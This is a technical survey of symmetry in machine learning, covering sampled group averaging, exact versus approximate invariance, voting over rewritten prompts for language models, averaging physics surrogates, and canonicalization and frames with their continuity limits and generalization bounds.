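Sampling works much less well for the maximum over an orbit. If f is large at only one point of the orbit, a random sample of m group elements will probably miss that point unless m is comparable to |G|.

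### One sample for all functions

The formula applies when f is fixed before the sample is drawn. If f is chosen afterwards, averaging over the sample may leave it unchanged. For example, suppose the group consists of the eight sign changes of three coordinates, and the sample consists of two of them, one that flips x₁ and x₂ and one that flips x₂ and x₃. Neither changes the product x₁x₂x₃, so the sample average of this function is the function itself, although its average over the whole group is 0.

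The same problem arises for any sample of fewer than n elements from the group of sign changes on n coordinates. Some nonempty set of coordinates has the property that every sampled element flips an even number of them, because each element gives one linear equation modulo 2 and there are fewer equations than the n unknowns. The product of the coordinates in this set is unchanged by every sampled element, but its average over the whole group is 0. Since the group has 2ⁿ elements, a sample that works for all functions must contain at least n = log₂|G| elements.

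Tahmasebi and Weber (2026), in *Test-Time Symmetrization*, prove that order log |G| random elements are also enough, for every finite group. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sample satisfies

‖A_m f − Sf‖ ≤ (8/3)·√(log(|G|/δ)/m)·‖f⊥‖

for all functions f at once, where log is the natural logarithm.

The proof uses a random Cayley graph. Its points are the elements of the group, and m arrows lead from each element h to g₁h, …, g_m h. For a fixed input x, let F(h) = f(hx). Averaging f over the sample replaces the value of F at h with its mean over the m points to which the arrows lead. Constant functions stay as they are. The question is how much the operation shrinks every function with mean zero. A graph in which all such functions shrink by at least a fixed factor is called an expander, and Noga Alon and Yuval Roichman showed in 1994 that order log |G| random elements usually produce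 one. The bound follows in three steps:

1. Let T_i be the matrix that replaces F(h) with F(g_i h), and let P be the matrix that replaces F with its mean. Since T_i only permutes the |G| values of F, the matrix X_i = T_i − P never increases a function's mean square. Its expected value is 0.
2. The matrix Bernstein inequality limits how far a mean of independent random matrices can stray from its expected value. Here the probability that (X₁ + … + X_m)/m stretches some function by a factor of t or more is at most 2|G|·exp(−mt²/(2 + 2t/3)).
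3. For t < 1, the denominator is at most 8/3. Setting t = (8/3)·√(log(|G|/δ)/m) therefore makes the probability at most δ. For t ≥ 1 the bound holds trivially, because A_m never increases the norm of f⊥.

The logarithm comes from the factor |G| in the second step. This factor is the dimension of the space of functions on the group, and it appears because the sample has to work in every direction of that space. A single function has only one direction to control, so the logarithm arises from requiring the same sample to work for all functions.

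For the 20-node graph, log(20!) is 42.3. With δ = 0.01, log(|G|/δ) is 46.9, which gives the following errors as fractions of ‖f⊥‖.

| Random relabelings m | Typical error for one fixed function, 1/√m | Bound for all functions |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.25 | 4.6 (no information) |
| 334 | 0.055 | 1.0 |
| 1,336 | 0.027 | 0.5 |
| 33,400 | 0.0055 | 0.1 |

The bound gives no information until m reaches 334, a tiny fraction of 20!, and for permutations it also appears to be pessimistic. Tahmasebi and Weber computed the exact worst-case error for the symmetric groups on 3 to 7 points and found nearly the same curve for all of them. For sign changes of d coordinates, the worst-case error stayed at 1 until m was of order d, as the argument above requires.

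### Exact invariance can require every group element

An earlier paper, *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry* (Tahmasebi and Weber, 2025), compares how many group elements must be averaged over for exact and for approximate invariance. An averaging scheme assigns each element g of a finite group a weight ω(g), with the weights summing to 1, and replaces f(x) with Σ ω(g) f(g⁻¹x). The weights must be the same for every input, which excludes frames. The averaging complexity of a family of functions is the smallest number of nonzero weights a scheme needs to make every function in the family invariant. For approximate invariance, the scheme only has to reduce the mean squared difference between f(x) and f(gx) to a fraction ε of its original value.

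The number of group elements needed in the average depends on the family of functions being averaged. If the family contains only constants, one element is enough. For linear functions of 20 coordinates under permutations, the 20 cyclic shifts are enough, because the cyclic group and the full permutation group have the same invariant linear functions. By the earlier count of invariants, the three cyclic shifts of three coordinates are enough for polynomials up to degree 2, but not for degree 3.

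If the family of functions is rich enough, the average cannot leave out any group element. Suppose the orbit of x has |G| distinct points and the family contains a function f that is 1 at x and 0 at the other points of the orbit. At hx, every term of Σ ω(g) f(g⁻¹hx) is zero except the one with g = h, so the sum is ω(h). If the result is invariant, ω(h) is the same for every h, and all the weights equal 1/|G|.

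Polynomials of degree |G| − 1 can take any values at |G| points, so they form such a family. Tahmasebi and Weber show that a much lower degree is often enough. They start from a finite-dimensional space of continuous functions that the group maps to itself, and assume that every element except the identity changes at least one of these functions. They then enlarge the space to include products of up to K of its functions. For permutations of d coordinates, starting from the linear functions, K = d(d+1)/2 − 1 suffices. With 20 coordinates, exact invariance of all polynomials of degree up to 209 therefore requires all 20! permutations. Approximate invariance needs only on the order of log |G|/ε elements, whatever the family.

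The comparison concerns schemes that must work for every function in the family. A particular network may need fewer elements, and one that is already invariant needs only one. Averaging over about log |G| elements can also still leave a large error. Tahmasebi and Weber illustrate their result with a function on the plane averaged over 5 ≈ log 100 random elements of a group of 100 rotations. The formula for a fixed function gives a typical error of ‖f⊥‖/√5, or about 45 percent of ‖f⊥‖.

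### Asking a language model the same question in different forms

A language model reads a graph as text, such as a list of numbered nodes and a list of edges. Renumbering the nodes changes the text but not the graph, and may change the model's answer. Models that write out their reasoning before answering can also give different answers to the same prompt, because they sample each word from a probability distribution. A common way to improve accuracy, called self-consistency, is to sample several answers to one prompt and take a majority vote.

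*Test-Time Symmetrization* gives an argument that sampling repeatedly from one prompt cannot replace rewriting the prompt. Suppose two models behave identically on the original prompt, but on every other version of it, one answers yes and the other answers no. Averaged over all versions, the first model favors yes and the second favors no. A procedure that queries only the original prompt gets the same information from both models, so it must return yes with the same probability for both. If each model is equally likely, the procedure disagrees with the model's averaged decision at least half the time, however many answers it samples. The averaged decision may itself be incorrect.

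A variance calculation shows how to divide a fixed number of queries. Let V be the variance between versions in the probability of a given answer, and let W be the average variance of a single sampled answer around that probability. With m random versions and r answers to each, the share of that answer in the vote has variance

V/m + W/(mr).

If the total mr is fixed, so is the second term, and the first term is smallest when every answer comes from a different version. With only one version, V is not reduced.

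Tahmasebi and Weber tested this on four open models with fixed weights: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-mini. These models are small by the standards of late 2026, so we cannot infer from the results how sensitive the strongest current models are to rewriting. The graph tasks used random graphs with 8 to 24 nodes, which were rewritten by renumbering the nodes and reordering the edges. In a deduction task, the model had to find the tallest of k people from k − 1 comparisons. Rewriting reordered the comparisons and exchanged "A is taller than B" with "B is shorter than A". The table gives accuracy in percent for one answer, a vote over 16 answers to one version, and a vote over one answer to each of 16 versions.

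| Task | Model | One answer | 16 answers, one version | 16 versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting edges, 24 nodes | Qwen2.5-7B | 42 | 81 | 92 |
| Counting edges, 16 nodes | Llama-3.1-8B | 28 | 60 | 70 |
| Counting edges, 16 nodes | Phi-4-mini | 71 | 89 | 99 |
| Counting edges, 16 nodes | Qwen2.5-14B | 63 | 71 | 69 |
| Degree of a node, 16 nodes | Qwen2.5-14B | 83 | 85 | 94 |
| Degree of a node, 24 nodes | Qwen2.5-7B | 44 | 40 | 38 |
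| Tallest of 11 people | Qwen2.5-7B | 51 | 79 | 99 |

The two votes took about the same compute, since the number of generated words hardly depended on the version. For the first row, the paper also reports a comparison in which accuracy was 100 percent with 16 versions, 83 percent with 16 answers to one version, and 89 percent with 64 answers to one version. Splitting the 16 queries among different numbers of versions gave results in line with the variance formula. On the same task, accuracy was 82 percent with one version, 91 with four, and 93 with both eight and sixteen.

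A vote can be correct far more often than the individual answers it combines. On the 24-node graphs, Qwen2.5-7B counted the edges correctly in 38 percent of the individual versions, and in all 16 versions for only 6 percent of the graphs. The vote was correct for 92 percent of the graphs, because the correct answers were all the same number while the wrong ones were spread over several.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Tahmasebi and Weber permuted the four options. The correct letter moves with its option, so they translated each answer back to the original order before voting, as in the equivariant average. Accuracy rose from 91.8 percent for a single answer to 94.6 percent with 16 orderings, 2.6 points above a vote that used the same amount of compute on the original ordering. Without the translation, accuracy was 24.4 percent, no better than guessing.

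### When rewriting did not help

On the graph tasks, Tahmasebi and Weber compared the two votes for 98 combinations of model, task and graph size. Rewriting was significantly better in 24 and significantly worse in 3. With 95 percent intervals, chance alone would produce two or three significant results in each direction, far fewer than the 24 gains. The three losses may not be chance either, because all of them occurred when models had to decide whether an 8-node graph contains a cycle. The models tended to answer yes even when there was no cycle, and voting reinforces an error that most versions share.

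Rewriting also did not help when a model failed on every version, as with counting triangles, or when its answer barely depended on the version. Changing the order of the examples in a sentiment-classification prompt changed the model's answer on only 6 to 8 percent of queries, and averaging over orders changed accuracy by less than half a point.

Data augmentation can make averaging unnecessary, as shown by a small transformer trained from scratch to count edges. After training on graphs written in one standard format, it was 100 percent accurate on that format and 85 percent accurate on random rewritings. Averaging over 16 rewritings raised the 85 percent to 99.5 percent. When even a tenth of the training examples were randomly rewritten, the network became invariant, so averaging made no further difference.

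If a task has no exact group, another language model can paraphrase the prompt, but the paraphrases may change its meaning. Phi-4-mini preserved all the edges in 88 percent of its descriptions of 12-node graphs but in only 67 percent for 24-node graphs. With only the correct descriptions, Qwen2.5-7B gained 9.8 points over repeated sampling when counting edges in the smaller graphs. On the larger graphs, averaging over all available paraphrases gave 87 percent, compared with 100 percent for exact rewritings.

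To measure the sampling error directly, Tahmasebi and Weber recorded the probabilities that the models assigned to each possible one-word answer. For graphs with 8 to 32 nodes, log |G| rose from about 25 to more than 300, but the relative error stayed within about 10 percent of 1/√m. The formula for a fixed function predicts this, because the models were fixed before the rewritings were drawn. The experiments support using a few random rewritings, but they don't test the logarithmic law, which matters when the same sample must work for functions chosen after it is drawn.

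### One random transformation per time step

Trained networks can replace slow physics simulations. Such a network predicts a system's next state from its last few states, then uses that prediction as input for the following step. Zhou and colleagues averaged trained networks from The Well, a public collection of physics simulations, over symmetries without retraining them. They transformed the input, ran the network, and undid the transformation on the output. Foit, Hogg and Villar (2025) had also averaged trained networks without retraining in an earlier version of the same tests, described in *Group Averaging for Physics Applications*.

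They compared two kinds of averaging. The first used all the rotations and reflections that preserve the grid, eight for a square and four for a rectangle, and needed that many network runs per step. The other applied a single random shift at each time step, so it needed no more runs than the original network. The table gives the root mean squared error divided by the standard deviation of the true field, so a value of 1 means the prediction is no better than a constant.

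| Simulation | Steps ahead | Original network | All rotations and reflections | One random shift per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-propelled particles | 1 | 0.063 | 0.035 | 0.066 |
| | 10 | 0.938 | 0.594 | 0.803 |
| Reacting chemicals | 1 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| | 50 | 0.530 | 0.453 | 0.357 |
| Heat convection | 1 | 0.065 | 0.054 | 0.065 |
| | 20 | 0.627 | 0.589 | 0.526 |

The random shift did not reduce the error at the first step but clearly reduced it later. For the chemicals and for convection, it eventually did better than the full average over rotations and reflections, even though it took less computation.

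The formula predicts the lack of a gain at the first step. For m = 1, the expected squared error is ‖f* − Sf‖² + ‖f⊥‖², the same as for the original network. The later gain comes from drawing a new shift at every step. Suppose a network adds 0.01 too much to the left half of the picture at each step and 0.01 too little to the right half. If the picture stays in one position and the errors simply add up, every point is off by 1 after 100 steps. With random shifts, each point receives +0.01 or −0.01 with equal probability at each step, so the errors partly cancel and their typical sum is 0.01·√100 = 0.1. Real dynamics can amplify early errors, which makes the gain smaller, but the same cancellation occurs.

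More samples per step help further. In a simulation of hot and cold gas mixing, one random shift raised the error at the first step from 0.142 to 0.171, while eight shifts gave 0.144. Ten steps ahead, the errors were 0.579 for the original network, 0.537 with one shift and 0.487 with eight. Averaging did not help in a simulation of shear flow, because the starting conditions lacked the symmetry of the equations.

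### Solving equations instead of summing

Averaging over a random sample of group elements gives approximate invariance. For models that are linear in their coefficients, one can compute the exact average Sf without summing over the group, because Sf is also the invariant function closest to f.

Let f = c₁φ₁ + … + c_rφ_r, where φ₁, …, φ_r are orthonormal functions whose span the group maps to itself. Transforming the input by g changes the coefficient vector c to D(g)c for some r×r matrix D(g), so f is invariant exactly when D(g)c = c for every g. Most of these equations are redundant, because if c satisfies the equations for g and h, then D(gh)c = D(g)D(h)c = c. The equations therefore only need to be imposed for a generating set, a set of elements from which all the others can be composed.

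All 20! permutations of 20 coordinates can be built by repeatedly composing two of them, the swap of the first two coordinates and the cyclic shift. A linear function with weights w₁, …, w₂₀ is invariant under the shift only if all its weights are equal. The vector with equal weights that is closest to w has the mean weight in every position, and averaging over all 20! permutations gives the same vector.

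Every finite group G has a generating set of at most log₂|G| elements. We can build one by repeatedly adding an element outside the subgroup generated so far. Each addition at least doubles the size of that subgroup, because the size of a subgroup divides the size of any finite group that contains it.

Soleymani, Tahmasebi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning with Exact Invariances in Polynomial Time*, turn this into a learning algorithm for the setting of Tahmasebi and Jegelka, with inputs spread uniformly over a compact smooth space of dimension d and a target with s > d/2 square-integrable derivatives. The basis functions are the waves on that space. From n examples (x_i, y_i), the algorithm proceeds as follows:

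1. Estimate the coefficient of each wave φ_ℓ by the mean of y_iφ_ℓ(x_i) over the examples.
2. Keep only the r waves of lowest frequency, where r is about n^(1/(1+2s/d)) and therefore smaller than √n.
3. Replace the estimated coefficients with the closest vector that satisfies D(g)c = c for every g in a generating set.

The new algorithm's running time is polynomial in n and log |G|. Computing an averaged kernel by direct summation takes on the order of n²|G| operations, or about 2.4 × 10²⁴ for 1,000 examples and the 20-node graph. The new algorithm relies on fast evaluation of the waves and the entries of D(g). It does not extend directly to deep networks, whose outputs are not linear in their weights.

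The expected error is of order n^(−s/(s+d/2)), the same as without invariance. The algorithm therefore guarantees exact invariance without worsening this rate, but it does not guarantee the reduction in the number of examples needed that Tahmasebi and Jegelka proved for the best invariant method. Whether any polynomial-time algorithm achieves that reduction for such smooth targets is an open question.

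An infinite group may have no finite generating set. *Efficient Learning and Symmetry Discovery under Exact Invariances* (Soleymani, Tahmasebi and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem with random group elements. The equations only have to single out the invariant vectors among those with r coefficients, which does not require generating the whole group. Suppose the equations so far still allow a non-invariant vector c. The elements that leave c unchanged form a proper subgroup, which has Haar measure at most 1/2. A random element therefore rules out c with probability at least 1/2, and each time it does, the dimension of the space of allowed vectors falls by at least one. The dimension can fall at most r times, so at most r elements that lower it are needed, whatever the size of the group.

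For functions on a circle, requiring invariance under one rotation is usually enough to guarantee invariance under all of them. A rotation through an angle α leaves a wave of frequency k > 0 unchanged only if kα is a whole number of turns, which has probability zero for a random α. This single requirement therefore removes every wave except the constant, whereas averaging over a few random rotations would only make the waves smaller.

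When the target lies in a fixed space of r functions, this method's error is of order q/n, the best possible rate, where q is the number of independent invariant functions in the space. For linear functions under permutations, q = 1, which matches the earlier comparison between fitting one shared weight and fitting ten.

The follow-up also covers the case where the symmetry group H is an unknown subgroup of a known finite group G. The algorithm draws random elements of G and keeps those whose equation does not noticeably increase the held-out error. If H contains a fraction κ of G, order (log |G|)/κ draws are enough to generate H with high probability. The guarantee assumes the target is a typical H-invariant function, since otherwise it could be almost invariant under a larger group, and the data would not be enough to distinguish that group from H.

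### Symmetry alone does not make training easy

Even if imposing invariance requires no extra computation, finding the right invariant function can take too long. In *On the hardness of learning under symmetries*, Kiani, Le and colleagues (2024) study this problem for gradient descent. With squared loss, the gradient depends on the labels y only through correlations E[y·h(x)], where h is a derivative of the network's output with respect to a weight. They therefore consider learners that can choose any functions h and receive these correlations up to a small error τ.

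Such a learner needs many queries if the target could be any one of many unrelated functions. Suppose there are N mutually orthogonal candidates, and that h and all the candidates have mean square 1. The squared correlations of h with the candidates add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² of them exceed τ in absolute value. For all other candidates, 0 is an acceptable answer to the query, so the learner cannot tell them apart. In the worst case it needs about Nτ² queries.

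Invariance reduces N, but often not by enough. On vectors of n entries ±1, the 2ⁿ products of coordinates are mutually orthogonal. Cyclic shifts group them into at least 2ⁿ/n orbits, and averaging over each orbit gives one invariant function, orthogonal to the others. For n = 100, this gives more than 10²⁸ functions. With τ = 0.001, each query can single out at most a million of them, so more than 10²² queries may be necessary. Invariance under all permutations would leave only 101 orbits, which would remove the difficulty for this family.

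Kiani and colleagues prove lower bounds on the effort needed to learn several families of symmetric functions, including shallow graph neural networks, convolutional networks, invariant polynomials and networks averaged over frames. This effort grows faster than any polynomial in the relevant input dimension, and for some families it grows exponentially. The bounds apply to learning every function in a family, so the targets that occur in practice may be easier to learn. Soleymani and colleagues obtain polynomial-time algorithms by assuming that a small set of known functions can represent or closely approximate the target.

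## Can one chosen input per orbit replace the average?

One can evaluate a function f at a single point of each orbit instead of averaging it over the orbit. A canonicalization is a map c that sends all points of an orbit to the same point of that orbit, so c(gx) = c(x) for every input x and group element g. Then f(c(gx)) = f(c(x)), so f∘c is invariant for any f. If f was already invariant, f(c(x)) = f(x), because x and c(x) lie on the same orbit. Evaluating f∘c takes a single run of the network per input, however large the group is.

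Canonicalization, which evaluates f at one chosen input per orbit, usually gives a different result from the group average. Under cyclic shifts, let c map each vector to the one in its orbit that comes first in dictionary order, so c(3,1,2) = (1,2,3) and c(2,1,3) = (1,3,2). For f = x₁ − x₂, canonicalization gives −1 on the first orbit and −2 on the second, while the average is 0 on both. For f = x₁x₂², canonicalization gives 4 and 9, while the averages are 25/3 and 23/3, so the two methods rank the orbits in opposite order.

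### Sorting, absolute values and principal axes

The map c(x) = |x| is a canonicalization for sign flips of a number, and sorting is one for permutations of a list of numbers. For translations of a point cloud, subtracting the mean of the points from every point works. Canonicalization doesn't require a uniform probability distribution over the group, which translations lack.

For rotations of a point cloud in space, a common method aligns the cloud with its principal axes:

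1. Subtract the mean of the points, so that the cloud x₁, …, xₙ is centered at the origin.
2. Compute the matrix C = Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ and its eigenvectors v₁, v₂, v₃ of length 1, in order of decreasing eigenvalue. The eigenvalue of v_j measures how widely the cloud spreads in that direction.
3. Replace each point xᵢ with its coordinates (v₁ᵀxᵢ, v₂ᵀxᵢ, v₃ᵀxᵢ) along these axes.

Rotating the cloud by R changes C to RCRᵀ and each eigenvector v to Rv. The coordinates stay the same, because (Rv)ᵀ(Rx) = vᵀx.

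This procedure does not quite give a canonicalization, because −v is an eigenvector whenever v is. Three axes allow 2³ = 8 choices of sign, of which four give a rotation and four also reflect the cloud. One can fix the signs with a further rule, such as requiring the sum of the cubed coordinates along each axis to be positive, or average over the remaining choices.

### Frames

Puny, Atzmon and colleagues (2021), in *Frame Averaging for Invariant and Equivariant Network Design*, introduced the second option as a general method. A frame F assigns to each input x a nonempty finite set F(x) of group elements such that

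F(hx) = hF(x)

for every h in the group, where hF(x) = {hg : g in F(x)}. The frame average of f is

(1/|F(x)|) Σ f(g⁻¹x), with the sum over g in F(x).

It is invariant because replacing x with hx leaves the terms of the sum unchanged. The elements of F(hx) are hg with g in F(x), and (hg)⁻¹hx = g⁻¹h⁻¹hx = g⁻¹x.

If the group is finite, F(x) can be the whole group, and the frame average is then the ordinary group average Sf. F(x) can also be a single element h(x), which gives f(c(x)) with c(x) = h(x)⁻¹x. A frame built from the principal axes is between these two in size. Averaging over all eight sign choices for the axes makes the output invariant under rotations and reflections, so a molecule and its mirror image get the same output. If the average uses only the four that give rotations, the two outputs can differ.

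A frame F(x) must have at least as many elements as the stabilizer of x, because if sx = x, then F(x) = F(sx) = sF(x). For example, two permutations sort the list (2,1,1), because the two 1s are interchangeable. Both produce the same sorted list, so one run of the network is enough. Puny and colleagues show that each distinct input produced by the frame always appears equally often, so one can skip the repeats or draw random elements of the frame without bias.

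Frames also work on graphs, where properties of the graph narrow down the possible orderings of its nodes. In one test, models had to classify graphs that simple graph networks cannot distinguish, and each training step used one random ordering. A model trained with orderings from the frame reached 100 percent accuracy, while one trained with orderings from all permutations reached 50 percent, which is chance. In another test, networks predicted the motion of five charged particles. The mean squared error was 0.0107 for an ordinary graph network, 0.0071 for an equivariant one and 0.0057 for the ordinary type averaged over a principal-axis frame.

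### Letting a network choose the representative

People have long standardized inputs with hand-written rules. Kaba, Mondal and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariance with Learned Canonicalization Functions*, proposed training a small network to do this instead. The small network outputs a group element h(x) and is equivariant, meaning h(gx) = gh(x), so h(x)⁻¹x is the same for all points of an orbit. A larger, ordinary network makes the prediction from h(x)⁻¹x. If the output should transform with the input, one then applies h(x) to the prediction.

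If a group element s other than the identity fixes x, then h cannot be equivariant at x, because h(x) = h(sx) = sh(x) would force s to be the identity. Kaba and colleagues therefore use a weaker condition for such inputs, under which h(x) can be any of the group elements that lead to the same representative.

They compared several methods on images of handwritten digits in random orientations.

| Method | Error in percent |
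|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | 4.90 |
| Ordinary network trained with random rotations | 3.30 |
| Principal axes | 3.35 |
| Small network with random, untrained weights, 4 rotations | 3.91 |
| Trained small network, 4 rotations | 2.41 |
| Trained small network, 64 rotations | 1.99 |
| Rotation-equivariant network of the same size, 4 rotations | 2.36 |
| Rotation-equivariant network of the same size, 64 rotations | 2.28 |

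The orientation that the small network chooses for each digit changes during training, so the prediction network is trained on each digit in several orientations, much as with data augmentation. To check whether this explains the gain, Kaba and colleagues froze the trained small network and retrained the prediction network from scratch. The error was 2.05 percent, so most of the gain comes from the chosen orientations themselves.

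When PointNet, a standard point-cloud network, was trained on upright household shapes from ModelNet40 and tested on shapes in arbitrary orientations, it classified only 19.6 percent correctly. Learned canonicalization raised this to 79.6 percent but lowered accuracy on upright test shapes from 85.9 to 79.9 percent. Processing the test set took 18 seconds without canonicalization, 20 seconds with it and 30 seconds with an equivariant version of PointNet.

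*Eq.Bot* (2026) applies the method to robots that manipulate objects. In real-world tests, a lightweight canonicalization network raised the average success rate from 63.3 to 73.3 percent. The system uses only quarter turns because finer rotations do not map a square pixel grid to itself and would require interpolation.

Choosing one pose for the whole input can hide similarities between its parts. Lippmann and Hamprecht give the example of a molecule with two substructures that differ only by a half turn. Local canonicalization chooses a separate orientation for each neighborhood, so the network receives the same input for both substructures.

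### A small change can switch the representative

The four labeled points (a,0), (−a,0), (0,1) and (0,−1) form a cloud in the plane. If a = 1.01, the cloud is widest horizontally, so the first principal axis is horizontal and the first point gets the coordinates (1.01, 0), up to sign. If a = 0.99, the cloud is widest vertically, and the first point gets the coordinates (0, 0.99), up to sign. Changing a from 1.01 to 0.99 barely moves the points but rotates the cloud's representative by a quarter turn. At a = 1 the spread is the same in every direction, so the principal axes are not defined.

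Now let f be the square of the first coordinate of the first point. As a falls from 1.01 to 0.99, the value of f after alignment drops from 1.02 to 0. Averaging over the signs of the axes doesn't remove this jump, because squaring removes the sign. The average of f over all rotations is a²/2, which changes only from 0.51 to 0.49.

Puny and colleagues point out that eigenvalues are rarely exactly equal, but that the frame can change abruptly when they are nearly equal. Some objects have equal eigenvalues by design. A square table, for example, spreads equally far in both horizontal directions.

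These jumps do not prevent accurate approximation. Let f* be a continuous invariant target, and suppose the network f is within ε of f* at every representative. Since f*(c(x)) = f*(x), the canonicalized network is within ε of f* at every input, so its jumps are at most 2ε. Before the network has learned the target well, the jumps can be large, so nearly identical inputs can produce very different outputs.

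### Some groups have no continuous canonicalization

If c is continuous, then f∘c is continuous for every continuous f. The converse also holds, because f can be each coordinate in turn. Sorting a list of numbers is continuous, and so is taking the absolute value. A natural extension of sorting to points in the plane is lexicographic sorting, which orders points by the first coordinate and uses the second to break ties, but it is not continuous. The points (0,1) and (0.01,0) are in order, but moving the second point to (−0.01,0) puts it first.

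Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024), in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, prove that no other rule for ordering the points is continuous. For two points in the plane, an elementary argument shows this. Suppose the points are opposite each other on a circle, at p and −p, and a continuous canonicalization lists p first. As the pair rotates through 180 degrees, the point listed first must move continuously, so it cannot jump to the other side of the circle, and it ends at −p. But the two points now occupy the same two positions as at the start, so the canonicalization must list p first, which is a contradiction.

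The theorem covers permutations of n ≥ 2 points in two or more dimensions. It also covers rotations of n points in d dimensions if n ≥ d ≥ 2, and rotations together with reflections if n > d. With fewer points, Dym and colleagues construct continuous canonicalizations for the last two groups.

Small frames have the same problem. Suppose a finite group acts with trivial stabilizers on a connected set of inputs, and the frame average of every continuous function is continuous.

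1. The points g⁻¹x are all different, so if F(x) changed abruptly, the frame average of some continuous f would jump. Hence F stays the same under small changes of x.
2. Since the set of inputs is connected, F is the same at all of them.
3. In particular F(x) = F(gx) = gF(x) for every g, and only the whole group satisfies this.

Points in the plane can move into any order without meeting, so the lists of n distinct points form a connected set. A frame that preserves continuity must therefore contain all n! permutations. Numbers on a line cannot change their order without meeting, so the theorem does not rule out sorting them. Dym and colleagues show that for rotations of two or more points in the plane, no finite number of rotations per input is enough to preserve continuity.

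### Weighted frames

The theorem about frames assumes equal weights. Dym and colleagues restore continuity by letting the weights depend on the input, so that a group element has weight zero at any input where it would jump.

For rotations of n points in the plane, let gᵢ be the rotation for which gᵢ⁻¹x has its i-th point on the positive horizontal axis, and use the weighted average

w₁(x)f(g₁⁻¹x) + … + wₙ(x)f(gₙ⁻¹x).

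The rotation gᵢ jumps only when the i-th point passes through the origin. Let rᵢ be the distance of the i-th point from the origin and r the largest of these distances. The weight wᵢ can be proportional to max(0, 2rᵢ/r − 1), scaled so that the weights add up to 1. A point near the origin then has weight zero. Rotating the cloud changes neither the distances nor the aligned clouds, so the average is invariant. In the example with four points, the result changes from 0.515 at a = 1.01 to 0.485 at a = 0.99, whereas principal axes gave 1.02 and 0.

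For permutations, one can build a weighted frame by fixing several directions and sorting the points along each. Each ordering gets a weight proportional to the smallest gap between neighboring points in that direction, so the weight falls to zero as two points are about to change places. The directions must be chosen so that every cloud of distinct points has no ties along at least one of them. For n points in d dimensions, d(n − 1) generic directions are enough. Three points in the plane need four, because for any three directions some triangle has a side perpendicular to each. (Dym and colleagues give d(n − 1) in their summary but n(d − 1) in one of their theorems, which would be three here.) For 100 points in the plane, the weighted frame has at most 198 orderings, compared with 100! for the full group.

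For rotations in space, the corresponding frame has up to n(n − 1) elements, or 380 for 20 points. One can sample elements with probabilities equal to their weights, which introduces some random error.

Dym and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits they had converted to clouds of 100 randomly ordered points. They trained a small ordinary network with one random element per step and used more elements at test time.

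| Treatment of the order | Runs per test input | Accuracy in percent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 25.5 |
| Random permutations | 25 | 22.6 |
| Sorting by the first coordinate | 1 | 85.6 |
| Weighted frame, fixed directions | 1 | 75.5 |
| Weighted frame, fixed directions | 5 | 85.6 |
| Weighted frame, fixed directions | 25 | 88.4 |
| Weighted frame, random directions | 25 | 88.7 |

Most of the gain comes from replacing random permutations with a consistent order. Continuity adds about three points with 25 runs per input. With five runs, both weighted frames are only about as accurate as a single discontinuous sort.

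*Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) instead chooses the transformed input on which the prediction network itself is most confident. The chosen transformation can still jump, but only when two versions tie. For a single score, the method returns the maximum over the orbit, and this maximum changes continuously even when the version attaining it jumps.

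### Counting balls to compare error bounds

Sverdlov, Hordan and colleagues (2026), in *When and How to Canonize*, ask how a discontinuous choice affects learning. Their measure is the covering number N(A), the smallest number of balls of radius ε that together contain a set A. If a model has m training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

|test loss − training loss| ≤ Lε + M√((2N ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ))/m).

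Here M is the largest possible loss, and L depends on how steeply the model, the target and the loss can vary. The set to cover depends on the method:

- For a model without built-in symmetry, N = N(K), where K is the set of all inputs.
- For a canonicalized model, N = N(c(K)), which covers only the representatives.
- For a group average or an invariant architecture, N = N(K/G), which covers the orbits. The distance between two orbits is the smallest distance between their points.

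These numbers satisfy

N(K/G) ≤ N(c(K)) ≤ N(K) ≤ |G|·N(K/G),

where the last inequality is for finite groups. The representatives form a subset of K, which gives the second inequality. The first holds because two orbits are never farther apart than their representatives, so any cover of the representatives also covers the orbits. By this measure, canonicalization is at best as good as averaging and at worst no better than ignoring the symmetry. Sverdlov and colleagues caution that the bounds may not be tight and that L can differ between methods.

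Sorting a list of numbers is a best case. The distance between two sorted lists equals the smallest distance between any reorderings of them, so N(c(K)) = N(K/G). The same holds for the absolute value. A map c can match distances exactly like this only if it is continuous, so no such c exists where the theorem of Dym and colleagues applies.

An artificial rule for sign flips shows the worst case. Let c(x) = |x| if |x| > 1/2 and c(x) = −|x| otherwise. The orbits of inputs near 1/2 and −1/2 form one small cluster, but their representatives form two, one near 1/2 and one near −1/2. Covering the representatives takes two balls, as many as without canonicalization.

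Lexicographic sorting behaves badly even on the natural set of clouds with n points in the unit cube. If all the points have nearly the same first coordinate, tiny differences in it determine the order, and the other coordinates can appear in any order. When 1/(2ε) is a whole number of at least 2, this leads to

N(c(K)) ≥ (1/(2ε))^((d−1)n+1),

which grows exponentially with n. To cover the orbits, one can divide the cube into kᵈ cells, where k is 1/(2ε) rounded up, and count only how many points lie in each. This gives at most C(n + kᵈ − 1, n) possibilities, which is a polynomial in n. For 100 points in the plane and ε = 1/4, lexicographic sorting needs at least 2¹⁰¹ ≈ 2.5 × 10³⁰ balls, whereas 176,851 are enough for the orbits.

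A Hilbert curve is a continuous curve that passes through every point of the cube. Sorting points by their position along a fine approximation of it keeps neighbors in the order close together in space. Point Transformer V3, a widely used point-cloud network, orders its points this way. Sverdlov and colleagues prove that with this ordering the covering number grows at most polynomially in n.

However, this polynomial has a high degree, about 128 for the plane and ε = 1/4. In that case, the bound drops below the exponential one only for clouds of more than about 430 points. For 100 points, the bound is about 10⁶⁶ balls, more than the 4¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ that suffice for the unsorted clouds. The theorem therefore explains an advantage only for large clouds.

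### Point clouds and images

On ModelNet40, Sverdlov and colleagues measured how far each test shape is from the nearest training shape of the same class, and how well networks classify them. They used an ordinary network for the first three rows and Deep Sets for the last, because averaging over all orderings was infeasible.

| Treatment of point order | Mean distance to nearest training shape | Test accuracy in percent | Training minus test accuracy |
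|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.382 | 44.1 | 55.9 |
| Lexicographic | 0.299 | 69.2 | 25.6 |
| Hilbert curve | 0.195 | 74.2 | 8.2 |
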